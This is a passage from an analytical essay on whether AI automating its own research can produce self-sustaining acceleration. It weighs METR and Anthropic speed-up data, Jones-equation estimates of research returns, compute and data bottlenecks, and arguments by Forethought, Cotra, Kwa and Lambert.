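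Gains on single tasks can be much larger but less meaningful. Tom's Hardware reports on an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Experts have worked on real training code for years, so it can't become 52 times faster with each new model. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. That result is probably more useful for everyday research than the speedup, because the tasks researchers face are vague.

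### From faster researchers to faster models

If a company's researchers work 2.5 times as fast, its models improve less than 2.5 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Greenblatt in which the overall research speed-up equals the researcher speed-up to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute to the power of 0.45. With no extra compute, a researcher speed-up of 2.83 gives an overall speed-up of 1.77, and doubling the overall speed requires a researcher speed-up of about 3.5.

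Cotra makes the requirement stricter by counting training compute separately. Suppose that half of past progress came from better algorithms and half from larger training runs. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (half of three plus half of one is two). Suppose also that experiments and labour matter equally for finding better algorithms. Labour must then increase ninefold (three squared). With other reasonable assumptions, Cotra finds that labour must increase by a factor of about four to nine.

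Even that may be too low by now. A faster lab uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. The help from AI then has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore thinks the labour speed-up behind a doubling might be around tenfold today, close to the twelvefold gain staff reported in October. The match is suggestive at best, since each number could easily be off by a factor of two.

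Kwa's estimated labour speed-up of 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026 would, by the same calculation, make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and total progress about 1.3 times as fast. METR's report implies that total progress was 1.7 times as fast in the autumn, which would require the labour speed-up to have risen from 2.5 to nearly 6 in about half a year. Self-reports tripled between March and October, so such a rise is possible, but the March survey and the October polls used different methods. METR's central figure may instead be somewhat too high. A true value between 1.3 and 1.7 would fit the code data, METR's own uncertainty and the 1.4 it found when it included all developers.

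### Choosing the experiments

All of this concerns AI as an assistant. People will still limit the speed of research unless AI can decide what to try as well as carry it out.

Anthropic publishes an index of how far it has automated its research and development. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent by August, though none of the work was fully autonomous. Claude did the rating, so the level depends on how generously it rates its own part. A constant bias could not explain the rise, but a change in the bias could explain some of it. Todd has extrapolated the trend and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, according to Mowshowitz, but the work that AI takes over first is likely to be the easiest.

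METR's interviews also suggest that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". In April, Anthropic had similarly said that the gains were more in engineering execution than in research judgement.

That judgement is improving quickly on at least one test. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran them, so the results reflect the choice of experiments rather than programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, the best models at the end of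 2025 needed roughly three times as much compute as the best human attempt.

This matters for the argument about bottlenecks because both Kwa and Cotra treat experimental compute as something that AI cannot increase. An AI that gets the same answer from fewer than half the experiments has in effect doubled the supply of compute. The evidence is still thin, since it covers only eight tasks and the experts did not have months to get to know the problem. It is also in tension with METR's November finding that none of the AI tests its models designed were useful. Models may have learned to decide which experiment would answer a given question before learning to decide which questions are worth asking.

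### Google DeepMind's steady line

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

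Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different account a few weeks later. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up if research is also getting harder. Suppose the same improvement takes twice as much work this year as last year, and AI doubles what the staff can do. The index then rises as much as it did last year, whereas without AI it would have risen less. Still, the October finding is better evidence on whether the pace has changed, because it rests on a measured trend, while the executive's interview remark doesn't quantify the effect.

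The same reasoning may explain part of the gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic. METR compared Anthropic with a relatively slow period in its past, so a similar contribution from AI would look larger at Anthropic than at a company with a steadier record. The two companies also use different internal indexes, and METR's analysis shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Timing could also explain some of the gap, because AI seems to have become the main cause of faster progress at Anthropic only during 2026, and a few months of faster progress are easy to miss on a trend line covering several years.

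Anthropic may also be ahead in using AI for research, though the published figures aren't enough to tell. Google DeepMind's numbers imply that about 12 percent of its code changes needed no human contribution, while Anthropic reports no fully autonomous work. But a code change can be a one-line fix, and Anthropic's index covers research and development as a whole. OpenAI's data on its own staff, which Naam used, suggest that AI was reliable there only on tasks of about 12 minutes, so a company can use AI heavily without having it run whole projects.

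A direct test would compare similar research teams with and without AI over several months and measure how much each team improves a model. It would be hard to find volunteers for the teams without AI, as METR saw when some developers refused to join its trial.

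## When does AI-driven research keep speeding itself up?

Even if AI doubles a company's pace of progress, the acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without more human researchers, more chips or growth in any other outside input. Better AI speeds up progress by doing more research, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make, which slows progress down.

### The Jones equation

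Economists compare these effects with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. For AI research, A stands for algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant, the equation is:

rate of improvement in A = A^(1−β) × L^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. It is normally lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount to A every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

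With any β above 0, human researchers can keep up steady percentage growth only if their number keeps rising. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how AI changes this. If AI does all the research, L is the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives:

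rate of improvement in A = A^(1−β) × A^λ = A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(λ−β). As A grows, this rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant (exponential growth) if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for progress to speed itself up as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

The ratio r is also the number of times A doubles each time total research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate it from the history of human research, before AI has replaced anyone.

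Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If r is 2, the second doubling needs 1.4 times as much work as the first, but twice as many AI researchers share it, so it takes 8.5 months. If r is 0.5, the second doubling needs four times as much work and takes 24 months.

| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
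| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 192 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| All five | 31 years | 5 years | 34 months |

If r is 2, infinitely many doublings take about 41 months in total, so growth is hyperbolic. If ideas never got harder to find (β = 0), each doubling would take half as long as the one before.

Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but λ affects how sharply it accelerates. If r is 2 and λ is 0.5, the second doubling takes 10 months instead of 8.5, and the whole series of doublings takes more than six years.

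Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a March 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, includes an example with r at 0.7. The first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although each doubling is slower than the last, AI software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year.

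### Why ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that the productivity of semiconductor research has fallen by about 6.8 percent a year, halving roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found declining research productivity in every industry, product and group of firms they examined.

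Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, objects that this is unsurprising. Chip density has doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips more than 30 million times as dense. The latest doubling added tens of millions of times as much density as the first, so it would be strange if it took no more effort.

Both descriptions fit the Jones equation. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings, while chip density doubled 25 times, so r is about 6. Forethought's March paper cites similar estimates by Davidson, of about 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, though these may be somewhat too high. Even the standard example of ideas getting harder to find has an r far above 1. Chip progress did not keep speeding itself up because companies still had to hire and train chip researchers, and denser chips did not create more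 of them. If AI did its own research, progress in AI would directly increase the research effort.

Evidence on single products may also exaggerate how quickly a whole field runs out of ideas. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes an argument by Aghion and colleagues that when a product becomes too hard to improve, companies replace it with a new one that is easier to improve. AI developers arguably did this in 2024, when they began putting more effort into training models to reason. If such switches continue, β for AI as a whole could be lower than β for any one method.

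The chip industry took four decades to increase its number of researchers 18-fold, but AI researchers could multiply much faster. If the AI workforce grew about tenfold a year, as effective compute has recently, it would be 18 times as large after 15 months. If no chips were added and algorithms improved threefold a year, the same growth would take a little over two and a half years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that after full automation, efficiency gains at today's pace would expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

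However, eighteen times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips each have far less computing power for testing their ideas, although better software lets some tests use less of it. If labour and experiments contribute equally to research, doubling labour alone raises research effort by only 41 percent, which halves r.

### Estimates of r

In Forethought's March paper, Eth and Davidson draw on Epoch AI's estimates of r. The main estimate is for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of research effort, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for gains that efficiency figures don't include, such as new abilities, Eth and Davidson guessed that r is between 1 and 4. They lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for the case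 where hardware is fixed.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, August 2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts from the same 1.4 and adjusts it step by step.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Historical estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
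| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware offers a fresh supply of easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Research becomes harder by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. The two papers' agreement is weak evidence because they share an author and a starting point.

The adjustment for experiments may be too small. Davidson and Houlden lowered r only from 4 to 3 because the experiments that matter most are about as large as the biggest training runs, and growing compute had not allowed companies to run more of those. But their model gives labour and experimental compute equal weight. If both grew at similar rates in the past, holding compute fixed should have cut r to 2. Their remaining adjustments would then bring it to about 0.8, and progress would slow down.

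Chan and colleagues cite newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At those values, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation, if r stayed constant and nothing else held research back. If experiments accounted for half of research effort and stopped growing, r would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95. Whether the estimates point to an explosion therefore depends mostly on how much research depends on experiments.

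The acceleration in Forethought's August paper is mild even with r at 1.2. With the paper's middle values for r and for the returns to extra parallel labour, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. Most of the speed-up comes from the first jump, when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden guess that this would make software improve about 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. The jump would be smaller if earlier AI had already found many of the easy improvements, which may happen.

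From these assumptions, they calculate a 60 percent chance that AI would make at least three years of progress in one year, and a 20 percent chance of at least ten. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The jump is separate from the later feedback, so a company could get several years of progress in one year even if r were below 1.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

The condition on r assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derived a version for the present situation, in which AI does only part of it. Progress in AI sustains its own acceleration if:

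return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the same quantity as r. The other two factors measure how much an algorithmic improvement increases research effort. In the simple model above, where AI does everything and L grows at the same rate as A, those two factors multiply to 1.

Cunningham and colleagues used rough public figures to estimate what the condition requires. Algorithmic efficiency has about tripled every year, and so have research staff and experimental compute, so they set the return to research at 1. They measured capability with the ECI, which rises by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. The 15-point figure looks reasonable because effective compute has grown about tenfold a year while the record ECI score has risen about 14 points a year.

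With these values, the loop sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

They then estimated the actual gain by comparing two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work as a programming agent, and studies at the time had not found that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by then Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

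Suppose researchers make algorithms 10 percent more efficient, which adds about 0.6 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, effort rises by roughly 10 percent, just enough to support another 10 percent improvement. If each point raises it by 9 percent, effort rises by less than 6 percent, a little over half of what another 10 percent improvement requires.

Several weaknesses in the estimate suggest the true figure is below 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. Labour is also only part of research effort. If experiments make up the other half, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles the total, which lowers the figure to about 4 percent a point. Some of the gain came from running more AI rather than from better AI. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown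 100-fold in six months.

The effect of the latest point could also be very different from the average over all 16. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added more than 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing, because each new generation of models has changed research more than the one before.

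The 15 percent threshold may be just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms and research effort grow.

| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Research effort, growth per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6× | 3× | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10× | 3× | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3× | 10× | 0.5 | 32% |

All three figures in the first column appear in published estimates of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the same 9 percent gain is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The last row shows the opposite case, in which research effort has grown much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, perhaps because AI use has increased rapidly. Algorithmic gains may also depend partly on larger training runs, in which case better algorithms would add less capability on a fixed supply of chips and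 the threshold would be higher.

The calculation therefore doesn't show that the loop is too weak. Chan and colleagues also write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't a separate measurement.

### Whether METR's findings change the estimate

Cunningham and colleagues finished their paper in September, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR's estimates imply that AI alone makes the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That figure is the total effect of AI so far, but the condition depends on how much each further improvement adds.

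The best public model from Anthropic gained 27 ECI points between September 2025 and November 2026. At 15 percent a point, research productivity would have had to rise more than fortyfold. The largest figure from inside the company, the twelvefold gain in the October staff polls, works out to just under 10 percent a point, even assuming AI was no help in September 2025. METR's own estimate of 1.7 times the total pace implies even less. If half of past progress came from better algorithms, that estimate means algorithms improved 2.4 times as fast. Spread over 27 points, this is about 3 percent a point, or somewhat more if research has become harder in the meantime.

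The most recent gains may have been larger than the average. Staff-reported gains tripled between March and October. If staff were already using a model as good as Claude Fable 5.2 in October, their models had improved by about 13 ECI points since Claude Mythos Preview, which is again about 9 percent a point. If their models had improved by only seven points, the gain would be about 17 percent a point, which is above the threshold. The surveys also used different methods, so neither result is reliable.

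METR's findings are stronger evidence that AI is speeding up research than that the speed-up can sustain itself, because Anthropic was also adding staff and chips. Self-sustaining acceleration is defined as acceleration that continues with both held fixed. The redacted estimates of the company's algorithmic progress might narrow the range considerably.

### Growth spurts

A feedback loop can also be strong enough to keep speeding up research for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think one is likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others.

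Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the compute used by that stage reduces the total from 100 units to 75, the next halving to 62.5, and the next to about 56. The total can never fall below 50, so progress on that stage can at most double overall efficiency. A single algorithm can also have its own limit. If a program uses a chip at half its maximum speed, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip.

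METR has seen something like this in a test of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. The agents seem to have used up the easy improvements. Full-scale AI research offers many more things to improve, so the plateau may come much later.

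Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models such a temporary acceleration with a reproduction number like the one for an infectious disease. An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person. AI progress amplifies itself if each improvement leads to more than one equally large improvement later on:

reproduction number = research gain from better AI × share of the gain that reaches the next model ÷ rate at which research gets harder

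The middle factor is easy to overlook. AI-written ideas add nothing to the loop if they fail evaluation, wait months for a human to review them or never make it into the next model. A company could strengthen the loop by fixing these delays and losses, even without a more capable model. As a research approach nears its limits, research gets harder much faster and the reproduction number falls back below 1, though a new approach could raise it again.

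In this model, adding staff or compute speeds up progress but doesn't change whether progress amplifies itself. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop, and a loop just above the threshold may at first be too slow to notice. This is another reason to be careful with METR's result, since a doubling of speed could come from a strong loop or from a large one-time benefit from coding agents.

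Measuring one company at a time could also miss the threshold. Suppose each improvement at either of two labs leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at the same lab and 0.4 at the other. Neither lab would sustain the acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Ideas can spread between labs through published papers, shared software and people who change jobs. Greater secrecy would reduce this spread.

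### How short a research cycle can get

Infinite progress after 41 months, as in the example with r at 2, would require ever shorter research cycles. Researchers have to design, train and test a better model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, and each adds a limited amount. Progress can still be faster than exponential, because each generation may bring a larger improvement than the last, but it can't become infinite by a fixed date.

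Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the example, the fifth doubling takes three months and every later one takes less. If each doubling needed a new three-month training run, the acceleration would end after the fifth doubling, 34 months in, with software 32 times as efficient as at the start. From then on, efficiency could grow at most 16-fold a year.

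Companies can get around this limit by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, using efficiency gains to shorten training instead of building a larger model, or aiming for several doublings per generation. Burtsev's model has a similar limit. A loop with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle can amplify an improvement at most 1.5-fold every six months, however much compute the company adds.

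### The slower loop through revenue

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed supply of chips, but better AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback loop with the one in which AI speeds up AI research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither loop is strong enough alone.

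Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI companies by adding up the strengths of the loops, which must total more than 1. On their rough figures, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to add more than about 0.44. Nobody has measured the strength of the economic loops well. AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year, but investors pay for most of the companies' spending. Investment can therefore grow before revenue does, and it can fall while the technology is still improving.

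In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth reaches a mathematical singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. This can happen even while there are tasks AI can't do, as long as automation advances quickly enough. But full automation of software research is a large assumption, and nobody knows how long the hardest tasks will take to automate.

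The date is also less informative than the direction of growth, because Ord's argument about cycle times applies even more strongly to hardware. A software improvement can speed up further research almost at once, whereas new chips usually depend on factories and data centres that take years to build. Revenue could push a weak software loop above the threshold, but much of the extra acceleration would come only as fast as companies could build those facilities.

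## What shortages or decisions could slow AI progress?

A shortage of computing power is more likely than any other shortage to stop AI progress from accelerating. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and some of the best ideas of the past decade seem to have helped mainly in very large training runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, even millions of AI researchers might not speed up progress for long. A shortage of human-written data looks more likely to slow progress than to end its acceleration. Money could become a serious problem within a few years, because the largest technology companies already spend more than they earn from their operations. Anthropic has also begun to slow down on purpose, but only slightly so far.

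### Computing power for experiments

AI research combines labour with computing power, and how much a chip shortage would slow it depends on whether the two are substitutes or complements. Labour and machinery are substitutes on a farm, which can replace many of its workers with machines. Drivers and cars are complements, so a taxi company with one car gains almost nothing from hiring a tenth driver. If labour and computing power are substitutes, a huge number of AI researchers could make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments. If they are complements, most of those researchers would be waiting for chips.

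The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Kwa and Cotra both assumed that σ was exactly 1 when they calculated how much AI progress would speed up if researchers worked faster. At that value, extra labour always helps, though each addition helps less than the last.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. They used data on wages, headcounts and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a lab buys more of it per employee, and they estimated σ from the size of that shift. Their first estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

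They then measured compute as the number of frontier experiments a lab's research chips could run, where a frontier experiment is a training run as large as those used for the newest models. This time the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

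Both estimates start from the fact that the labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. A single calculation became much cheaper over the decade, so the labs seem to have switched to the cheaper input, which would make compute and researchers substitutes. But the largest models grew even faster than computing costs fell, so the price of a full-scale experiment rose, and it rose faster than wages. On that measure, the labs spent more on experiments because they could not do without them, which would make compute and researchers complements. Which measure is right depends on whether researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale.

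The data are too weak to settle this, with only 27 yearly observations and headcounts that include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

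If σ is below 1, research has a maximum speed for any fixed supply of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard formula that gives labour and compute equal weight:

speed of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

With compute fixed at 1, the formula gives these speeds, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find:

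| σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.67 | 3.8× | 4× |
| 0.71 | 4.9× | 6× |
| 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| 0.91 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 32× | no limit |

In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily labor and capital can replace each other, is about 0.7 by one estimate. If AI research were similar, adding AI researchers alone could not make it more than about six times as fast.

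Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling. Economists usually study roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, but automation could increase research labour a thousandfold or more. Their estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Companies also reorganise production when one input becomes plentiful, and automated researchers might do this within weeks. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments, at least on models of the same ability.

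On this basis, Forethought thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1 and that a shortage of compute would have little effect in the early stages. The table suggests the effect would come somewhat earlier. With 1,000 times the labour, a σ of 0.83 already cuts the speed of research to a third of what it would be at a σ of 1, though that is still ten times today's speed.

Forethought also points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which suggests that these experiments were not the bottleneck. The argument is weaker if much of the measured improvement came from the larger training runs.

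### Gains that appear only at large scale

Researchers had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements had saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced. The total gain was still below 100 times after the researchers added estimates for improvements they had not tested.

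Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that on a logarithmic scale.

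Suppose a new method makes training ten times as efficient today but would make it 100 times as efficient in runs a thousand times larger. A company whose compute keeps growing will record a further tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency over the next few years without inventing anything else. If its supply of chips is fixed, the gain stays tenfold. The company may also miss the next such method, because it can look unimpressive in a small test.

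This would tie software progress to the supply of chips, though the evidence is limited. All the experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a large 2023 training run, so the 350-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. The study also leaves out the reasoning models developers have built since 2024.

A 2026 analysis by Epoch AI finds the argument suggestive but not conclusive. It estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, software would have become about a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, though their designs are not very different. Gains that depend on scale could explain part of this, and better training data probably explains much of the rest. AI also improved over the year before the analysis without much growth in training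 compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

The two findings have opposite effects on the chance of an intelligence explosion. Most estimates of r, the return to research effort, assume that software improves threefold a year, and a tenfold rate would raise them considerably. But if much of the improvement came from larger training runs, research effort contributed less and r is lower. The analysis concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author had thought, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software within a year at about 15 percent. That falls within Forethought's range of 10 to 40 percent for a similar gain without new hardware, although the analysis is more sceptical of an explosion.

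*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, September 2026) gives more weight to scale-dependence. If algorithms would improve only half as fast with training compute held constant, r would also halve, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Forethought's estimate of r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, below the threshold of 1.

### Data

Language models first learn from text that people have written, and good text is running short. Forethought thinks the limited quantity and quality of this text already reduce the benefit of larger training runs. *Slowdown After 2028* adds that developers are using up human-written text this decade, so later, larger runs will have no comparable new supply.

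Progress continued in 2025 despite this, because developers found new ways to train AI. One is reinforcement learning in simulated environments, such as a working copy of a company's software. Another is synthetic data, which AI generates. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments. OpenAI has reportedly also paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from.

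Some uses of synthetic data help developers who are catching up more than those in the lead. In an early example, a small model called DistilBERT learned from the output of a larger one, keeping 97 percent of the larger model's ability with about 3 percent of the training compute. Developers can only use this method after someone has built a better model to copy.

Forethought doubts that the amount of data would limit an intelligence explosion, because better software by definition achieves the same result with less compute and less data. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment. The quality of the data is a more serious problem. So far, developers have mostly collected and copied what skilled people know. Once AI is better than those people, it has to create better examples than any that exist. It can do this because a hard problem is often easier to set and check than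 to solve. A model can also think for a long time about each answer and train its successor on the results.

AI systems doing research could also be worse at using methods they invented than methods invented by people. Current models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. A method that AI invented last month would have almost no such literature, and AI needs many more examples than a person does. The difficulty would last until the AI systems had written enough training material or found ways to learn from less.

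Forethought argues that both problems would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If successive doublings of efficiency would have taken 12, 8.5 and 6 months, they might take 18, 13 and 9 instead. Progress would be slower but would still accelerate, and Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

The proportions are assumed to be equal, but nobody has measured them. If good data became harder to make with each step beyond human ability, later steps could stop getting shorter. Training data has already come close to the level of human experts in many areas without an obvious slowdown, which is reassuring.

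A shortage of data could slow progress more before AI takes over research than afterwards. Training a model on one kind of task improves its performance on other kinds only to a limited extent, and there are few recorded examples of good research judgement. If this continues, companies may have to build separate training environments for most parts of AI research. Forethought accepts that this might delay automation significantly.

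### Lost effort

Adding more AI researchers does not necessarily increase research output in proportion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that AI will become central to building AI but that friction will prevent runaway self-improvement.

AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but building a leading model requires making many ideas work together without damaging abilities that nobody is measuring. This difference could slow AI progress. When Lambert was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, an earlier technology called AutoML was supposed to automate the design of AI models, but it never changed the job.

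Another is the difficulty of using many agents at once. A researcher can usefully direct three or four, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 good tasks a day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law in computing:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work that stays slow + remaining share ÷ speed-up of the rest)

If 10 percent of the work has to wait for human judgement, even an unlimited number of agents can make the work as a whole at most ten times as fast. Agents based on the same model also tend to have similar ideas, so they repeat one another's work. People in a company will keep arguing over who gets its chips, and they are unlikely to let AI run unsupervised experiments on billions of dollars' worth of them.

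The argument about limited human attention has weakened more than the rest of this case. By Anthropic's own index, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, and AI can increasingly choose experiments and assign work to other AI. The argument about narrow targets has held up better, since METR still found models weak at tasks that require judgement.

Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, but doesn't say by what measure. That makes the prediction hard to test, because linear growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index has coincided with exponential growth in time horizons. Interconnects' earlier essay *State of play of AI progress* made a more specific prediction in 2025, that progress would not obviously accelerate because it was too closely linked to growth in compute to feed on itself. METR's finding that Anthropic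 now improves its models about twice as fast counts against that prediction, at least for one company.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that even fully autonomous AI research would not lead to runaway progress, because the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This is a much larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues found. They estimate that each ECI point raises research productivity by about 9 percent, against a threshold of 15 percent. With the same threshold, Naam's claim would imply a gain of only 1.5 to 3 percent per point.

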